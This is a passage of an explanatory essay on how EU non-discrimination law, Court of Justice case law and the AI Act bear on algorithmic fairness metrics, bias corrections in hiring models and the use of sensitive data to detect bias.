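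### How the Court chooses a comparison

Fairness metrics differ in what they make equal, and Weerts and colleagues find that the Court of Justice does not consistently use any one of them. The Court says that two situations need only be similar, not identical, in light of the nature and purpose of the measure in dispute. But it has not explained how it judges similarity, and in the dress-code cases the result depended heavily on the choice of comparator. The Court has been clear on a few points, for example that an employer may not restore equality by taking a benefit away from everyone.

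Protected characteristics also pose a problem for fairness metrics, because in law they both name identities, such as being a man or a woman, and stand for a history of disadvantage. A metric uses only the identity, as a column in a data set. Advocate General Kokott's reasoning about the pension cuts in *YS v NK* depended on the history of disadvantage.

Non-discrimination law also has several purposes, including distributing jobs and goods, protecting dignity, accommodating different ways of life and giving people access to institutions such as schools and hospitals. Identical treatment is enough for some of these but not others. This is why Weerts and colleagues say the law is not a decision tree. The questions in a decision tree are set in advance, whereas judges in these cases partly work out what to compare as they decide, and their answers can change as society changes.

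This step in the argument is the easiest to challenge. Westen makes a point about logic, but the Court has only been inconsistent in its past judgments, and the judges are free to announce a standard and keep to it. Under the strongest rival proposal, they would do part of this.

### A common measure for courts

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, agree that no metric can replace a judge. They call the Court's approach "contextual equality" and consider its flexibility intentional and useful. But they worry that without common statistics, companies can choose whichever metric makes their system look best.

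The choice of test can greatly affect how much protection a group gets. Some courts have asked whether the protected group makes up more than half of the people a rule harms and less than half of those it benefits, a test Wachter and colleagues call "negative dominance". It worked tolerably in early sex discrimination cases because women were about half the population, but it gives minorities less protection because their numbers are smaller. If a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, a rule that harms all 10 black employees would pass the test if it also harmed just 10 of the white employees.

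Wachter and colleagues propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. Among people who share characteristics R, it compares the protected group's share of those who lose out (D) with its share of those who benefit (A). There is a disparity if

D(R) > A(R)

If the two shares are equal for every R, the system meets conditional demographic parity. This measure covers both winners and losers. The Court called that the best approach in *Seymour-Smith* but has not followed it consistently.

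They illustrate it with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. In a published subset of six departments, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Conditional on department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a small gap in their favour.

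Wachter and colleagues want courts to see these percentages rather than a pass or fail result. A significance test would be less useful, because in a system that affects millions of people even a trivial gap is statistically significant. They also warn against searching through every possible R, since some groups will show a gap by chance. They say only judges can decide whether a disparity is illegal or justified, and that courts must choose the conditions and the threshold.

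The proposal would help claimants who cannot afford their own statisticians and make it harder for companies to pick a flattering metric. But it does not solve Westen's problem. Conditioning on department makes sense if the departments' admission rates are not themselves suspect. If a university gave fewer places to the subjects that women preferred, the same calculation would hide the effect on women. Wachter and colleagues disagree with the 2023 paper less than their proposal suggests, since they want courts to standardise the evidence and both groups leave the verdict to judges.

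### Four choices that numbers cannot make

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had ruled on the Proctorio and Facebook complaints, commissioned Weerts's 2026 report. She reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 data professionals about work in Dutch public bodies and other organisations with an important social function, such as banks and insurers. All 14 checked which groups their systems selected more or less often, and looked at error rates where they could. They hardly used individual or counterfactual fairness.

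Weerts reports a general view that conditional group metrics come closest to the legal test for indirect discrimination, if they are set up properly. To do that, the analyst must make four choices that the calculation cannot determine.

The outcome being compared must represent a real disadvantage. Being selected benefits a job applicant but disadvantages someone facing a fraud check. A higher risk score can count legally as a disadvantage even if it never leads to a check. Calibration is less useful here because it does not show who is more likely to be selected.

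The analyst must also choose which protected characteristic to test. Organisations usually know people's age and sex, but data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin or sexual orientation, so they often test only the groups they have data for.

The choice of reference population also matters. For fraud checks on small firms in one sector, the right comparison is with other firms in that sector, not with the Dutch population.

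The last choice is the threshold for action. Computer scientists often borrow the American four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's, but the rule has no legal force in the Netherlands. How a gap is presented can also influence people. One interviewee noted that the difference between selection rates of 0.25 and 0.30 can be described as 5 percentage points or as 20%.

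Some organisations choose a metric with the Aequitas fairness tree, a decision tree whose questions include whether an intervention punishes or helps people and whether the labels are reliable. Weerts advises caution, because an organisation must be able to explain why a metric suits its system. Other organisations describe the possible harm in everyday language before they look for a metric. That seems the better order, because they have to say what should be equal before they measure it.

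Her report also makes the 2023 paper's claim more precise. A metric can help to show a disadvantage and can inform the debate about justification without settling it. In one of her examples, a model selects 60% of men and 33% of women. The rates are 40% and 30% among applicants with little experience, and 80% for both groups among those with a lot of experience, so experience explains much of the gap.

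The employer must still show that the job requires that experience and that no reasonable alternative would disadvantage women less. Weerts adds that an alternative can be reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. The next step is to weigh the benefits against the harms, which the interviewees found one of the hardest parts of their work. Several said such decisions should not be left to them.

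The institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) agrees in its summary, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, that no threshold applies to every case. It advises organisations to leave out a doubtful variable when there is too little data for a reliable answer. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations have written a joint guideline on fairness methods for profiling, according to *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on the Eindhoven university news site Cursor. The non-binding guideline gives developers something like the common procedure that Wachter and colleagues wanted for courts.

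## Correcting a biased model: legal limits and duties under the AI Act

An organisation that finds a worrying gap between groups will usually want to close it. Computer scientists have designed many technical ways to do this, called fairness interventions, which change a model's data, training or outputs. EU law limits some of these interventions, and in some situations requires an organisation to act.

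### Three places to intervene

A developer can change the data before training. Faisal Kamiran and colleagues introduced a method that relabels borderline cases until both groups have the same base rate, for example by changing some women's labels from "not hired" to "hired". The method assumes that discrimination mostly affects people close to the cut-off.

A developer can also change the training itself. A model normally learns by minimising its errors, and the developer can add a penalty for unequal treatment, for example:

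prediction error + λ × |P(selected | man) − P(selected | woman)|

The larger λ is, the more accuracy the model gives up to bring the selection rates together.

The last option is to leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs. If the model scores applicants from 0 to 1, an employer might invite men who score at least 0.7 and women who score at least 0.6. The employer would then invite a woman who scores 0.65 but not a man with the same score.

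Weerts and colleagues point out that many of these methods, often called "de-biasing", enforce a fairness metric without addressing the cause of the gap. Equalising selection rates satisfies the metric perfectly whether the gap came from prejudiced recruiters or from unequal schooling, though the law may treat those two situations very differently.

### Equality by taking benefits away

In the earlier hiring example, one employer selected exactly the qualified applicants, 60 men and 30 women. It could reach demographic parity by selecting only 30 of the men. Both selection rates would then be 30%, but no woman would gain anything and 30 qualified men would lose an interview. Some fairness algorithms produce equality in this way, which is known as levelling down.

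The Court of Justice has favoured extending advantages to the disadvantaged group over removing them from the favoured one. In *Milkova* (2017), it held that redressing discrimination means giving the disadvantaged group "the same advantages as those enjoyed by persons within the favoured category". In *Cresco* (2019), a private employer had applied a discriminatory law on religious holidays. The Court held that the employer could not simply withdraw the holiday benefit from the workers who had it, but had to extend it to the others.

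The analogy with hiring is imperfect because an employer can give everyone a day off, but interviews and jobs are limited. Extending the benefit in the example would mean selecting 60 women, 30 of whom are unqualified according to the records. The rule in *Milkova* also applies only where there is a valid point of reference and only until new measures have restored equal treatment. The two cases are a good reason to avoid an algorithm that merely rejects more men, but they don't settle how an employer should allocate a fixed number of places.

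### Separate thresholds and quotas

Using a lower threshold for women looks like positive action, meaning measures that favour a group to make up for its existing disadvantage. The directives allow member states to adopt such measures but generally do not require them to. Not all national laws extend positive action to private firms, so a private employer must first check whether national law permits it.

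The Court of Justice has been strict about preferences in hiring and promotion. In *Kalanke* (1995), two employees of the Bremen parks department, Eckhard Kalanke and Ms Glissmann, applied to become section manager. A conciliation board found them equally qualified, and a Bremen law gave priority to the woman in such cases if women were underrepresented. The Court rejected the law because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority".

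Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court accepted a similar rule for promoting teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia. That rule had a saving clause, under which a man could still get the post if reasons specific to him tipped the decision in his favour. It also recognised that equally qualified men and women do not necessarily have the same chances, because stereotypes tend to favour men.

In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the University of Göteborg had appointed a sufficiently qualified woman as professor over a better-qualified man. The Court held that EU law ruled out such a preference even if the difference in merit was small. Preference is therefore allowed only between equally qualified candidates.

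Weerts and colleagues compare group-specific thresholds with these quotas and conclude that keeping them lawful "might amount to walking a tightrope". A year later, the same five authors argued in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) that changing the data or the training can also produce a quota, though a less visible one. If a larger share of the men are qualified, an accurate but imperfect model will give women lower scores on average. At a single threshold, it will then wrongly reject qualified women more often than qualified men, and wrongly accept unqualified men more often than unqualified women. To equalise those error rates, or the selection rates, the developer has to treat some people with the same score differently.

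They describe one version that might be lawful, in which an employer could treat two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than 0.05, and prefer the one from the underrepresented group. A person would need to review each preference and be able to override it, and the employer would have to show that the measure reduces a historical inequality among actual applicants.

Even this is uncertain, because judges would have to decide whether scores of 0.90 and 0.92 mean equal merit. The band also makes ties inconsistent, because a candidate with 0.92 ties with both a candidate with 0.88 and one with 0.96, but those two do not tie with each other.

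### When a correction prevents discrimination

The strict case law matters only if a correction counts as positive action. *The Neutrality Fallacy* mainly argues that many corrections do not. Calling them a preference assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral, and the paper identifies three forms of this mistake.

Hiring data may not be neutral. Recruiters may have underrated women, for example by looking for ambition and self-confidence and noticing these traits more readily in men. Weerts and colleagues argue that if the recruiters' decisions were discriminatory, a model that reproduces them is too. Correcting this measurement bias removes an unfair advantage that men already had.

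The legal character of the same selection can depend on whether the records are accurate. In the hiring example, the second employer selected 45 men and 45 women. If the records are right, the employer chose some of those women over better-qualified men, which *Abrahamsson* forbids. If past assessors overlooked qualified women, the same selection may only correct that mistake. To defend the selection, the employer needs evidence from outside the data, such as research on how the assessors worked.

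The employer also needs a correction that fits the mistake. Equalising selection rates may overcorrect if part of the gap reflects a real difference between groups. Weerts and colleagues prefer predicting a better target than past hiring decisions, collecting the data differently, or modelling the measurement error.

The second mistake is to assume that models are neutral. A model trained to minimise total errors may fit the majority well and a minority badly. A developer can give the minority more weight in training without necessarily making predictions worse for anyone else. Even using a protected characteristic as an input may be lawful if it harms nobody. For example, heart disease can present differently in women, so a diagnostic model may need data on the patient's sex.

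In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice rejected insurers' use of sex as a proxy for factors such as life expectancy and driving behaviour when setting premiums. Weerts and colleagues expect judges to reject a model that adds points for one sex without a causal reason, even if this makes the model more accurate.

The developers of the Dutch dating app Breeze, for example, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. They feared that this might count as preferential treatment. The institute answered in 2023 that the adjustment would not, and that Breeze was obliged to prevent its algorithm from amplifying users' preferences in a way that makes matching less accurate for those groups.

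The non-binding ruling supports the authors' position, since the institute treated a correction aimed at equal recommendation rates as preventing discrimination. But a dating app has no equivalent of a better-qualified candidate, so a court could accept the institute's reasoning for Breeze and still apply *Abrahamsson* to an employer.

The third mistake is to assume that acting on an accurate prediction is neutral, when the prediction alone does not determine which policy is right. The Austrian public employment service used a model to estimate jobseekers' prospects. It gave less support to people with more than a 66% chance of finding short-term work and to people with less than a 25% chance of finding longer-term work. The service called the system objective. Sweden also profiles jobseekers statistically, but it gives extra support to those with the worst prospects.

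This is true, but it helps a developer less than the other two arguments. Even if a decision rule reflects values, changing it to favour one group may still be preferential treatment. Weerts and colleagues accept that some decision rules could be positive action. Their point is stronger where a different rule helps a disadvantaged group without selecting people by group. They cite research on medical appointments, in which clinics used a model to predict which patients would miss their appointments and overbooked those slots. Minimising the wait of the worst-off group reduced the disparities at a similar cost.

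None of this creates a general duty to correct every inequality that a model picks up from society. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* the Court refused to require employers to design pension schemes around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. Under current law, an organisation must act when leaving the model unchanged would be unlawful discrimination. Weerts and colleagues would go further and require organisations to take active steps to prevent discrimination. An organisation would have to justify any target variable associated with a protected characteristic, take differences in accuracy into account and justify its decision rule. Weerts and colleagues compare this with the existing duty to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers.

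### The case against fair hiring systems

Robert Lee Poe, a legal researcher at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, argues that the same judgments are a reason to reject much of this work. In *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), he calls such systems "a high-tech evasion of law". He developed the argument with the computer scientist Soumia Zohra El Mestari and presented it at the same 2024 conference as *The Neutrality Fallacy*.

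Poe and El Mestari (2024) argue in *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that if groups in the real applicant pool have different base rates of qualification, an accurate model will select them at different rates. A developer can equalise the rates only by making the data less representative or the model less faithful to the data. That undervalues some applicants and overvalues others because of their group. The saving clause in *Marschall* required an objective assessment of each candidate, but the adjustment distorts that assessment before anyone compares candidates.

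Pechenizkiy and his co-authors object to forcing the results to be equal, but not to every fairness measure. An employer may measure disparities, recruit more widely and even remove a lawful criterion that disadvantages a group.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. *The Neutrality Fallacy* also predicts that enforced parity will fail in court if the records are reliable and the base rates differ. The two sides disagree mainly about how far to trust the records. Poe and El Mestari treat a model's ability to generalise as a form of objective assessment, but a model that generalises well may only be copying biased recruiters. Their argument therefore works against a tool that imposes parity by default, but not against a correction based on evidence that the recruiters were wrong.

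The legality of a metric depends on whether a developer has to treat equally qualified people differently to reach it. In his own paper, Poe therefore also goes too far when he suggests that metrics based on error rates and calibration would probably be just as unlawful as demographic parity. The employer who selected exactly the qualified applicants satisfied equalised odds without favouring anybody.

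Another judgment that Poe and El Mestari discuss, *Badeck* (2000), also weakens their conclusion somewhat. The Court accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were underrepresented, because an interview is not a final result. Many of the commercial tools they criticise screen applicants at an early stage. The law may therefore allow more leeway for a tool that guarantees qualified women an interview than for one that decides who gets the job.

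All these judgments concern preferences for women in employment, and none involved software. Until the Court rules on a corrected model, employers risk challenges from rejected men if they correct a model without supporting evidence, and from rejected women if they leave it uncorrected.

### The duty to look for bias

When Weerts and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper, the AI Act was still a proposal. They mention a draft rule that data sets should be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and ask what providers would have to do about bias and how much would be enough. The final Act only partly answers these questions.

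The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and welfare. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider must examine its data sets for possible biases that are likely to harm health and safety, negatively affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Under point (g), it must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases" (quoted in van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*).

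Article 10's duty to examine data sets is close to the active duty that *The Neutrality Fallacy* proposes, at least for data, because a provider can no longer wait for a complaint. The reference to fundamental rights may also extend the examination beyond the six characteristics in the directives, since the Charter's list includes property and social origin. But because Article 10 concerns data sets, it deals less directly with a harmful decision rule such as the Austrian one. The Act's rules on risk management may cover some of those cases.

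The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, note that it leaves the choice to providers, to technical standards and ultimately to the interpretation of non-discrimination law. The non-discrimination directives do not set a number either.

European standards should eventually supply more detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Even if a harmonised standard on bias were finished, following it would create a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act, not with the non-discrimination directives.

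The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could therefore be exempt from the duty for years if its vendor does not significantly redesign it.

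### Sensitive data as evidence of bias

A developer needs to know people's ethnic origin to find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group. Van Bekkum gives the example of an agency that looks for student-grant fraud using a student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. None of these directly reveals ethnic origin, but together they may predict it, and the agency can check whether they do only with data on ethnic origin.

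The GDPR generally prohibits the use of such data. Its special categories cover four of the six characteristics in the directives: ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. A developer could ask for explicit consent, but that consent would often be invalid. In the real audit behind van Bekkum's example, the auditors lacked the sensitive data and had to test for bias against groups that the law does not protect.

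The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so providers can use it to prepare for the later duty. It allows the newly added organisations to rely on the exception but expressly does not oblige them to look for bias.

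The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient to correct the bias. The organisation must restrict re-use of the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and control and document access. It may not pass the data to other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why it needed the data.

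Article 4a therefore helps developers detect proxies by removing a data protection obstacle, but it does not make every correction lawful, because the case law on positive action still applies. It also suits some fairness interventions better than others. A developer can use ethnic data to find and replace a biased target variable, then delete the data. But separate thresholds for ethnic groups require each new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete.

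Another amendment addresses the difficulty of proving discrimination. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination can request documentation from the authority that supervises the Act. That authority must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. In a case like Robin Pocornie's, an equality body could then examine how the exam software performed for dark-skinned students in general. Article 77 does not give individual claimants this right, and much of the documentation does not have to exist until the high-risk rules apply.

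The Act does not settle the paper's central legal questions: how large a disadvantage must be, when a proxy is inseparable from a protected characteristic, and when accuracy justifies a gap. It also divides responsibility awkwardly, because the provider of a hiring tool must examine the data for bias, while a rejected applicant would normally sue the employer. An employer may now use sensitive data to find out whether a purchased tool disadvantages an ethnic group. But the ban on passing those data to others seems to prevent the employer from sharing them with the vendor, who may be the only one able to repair the model.
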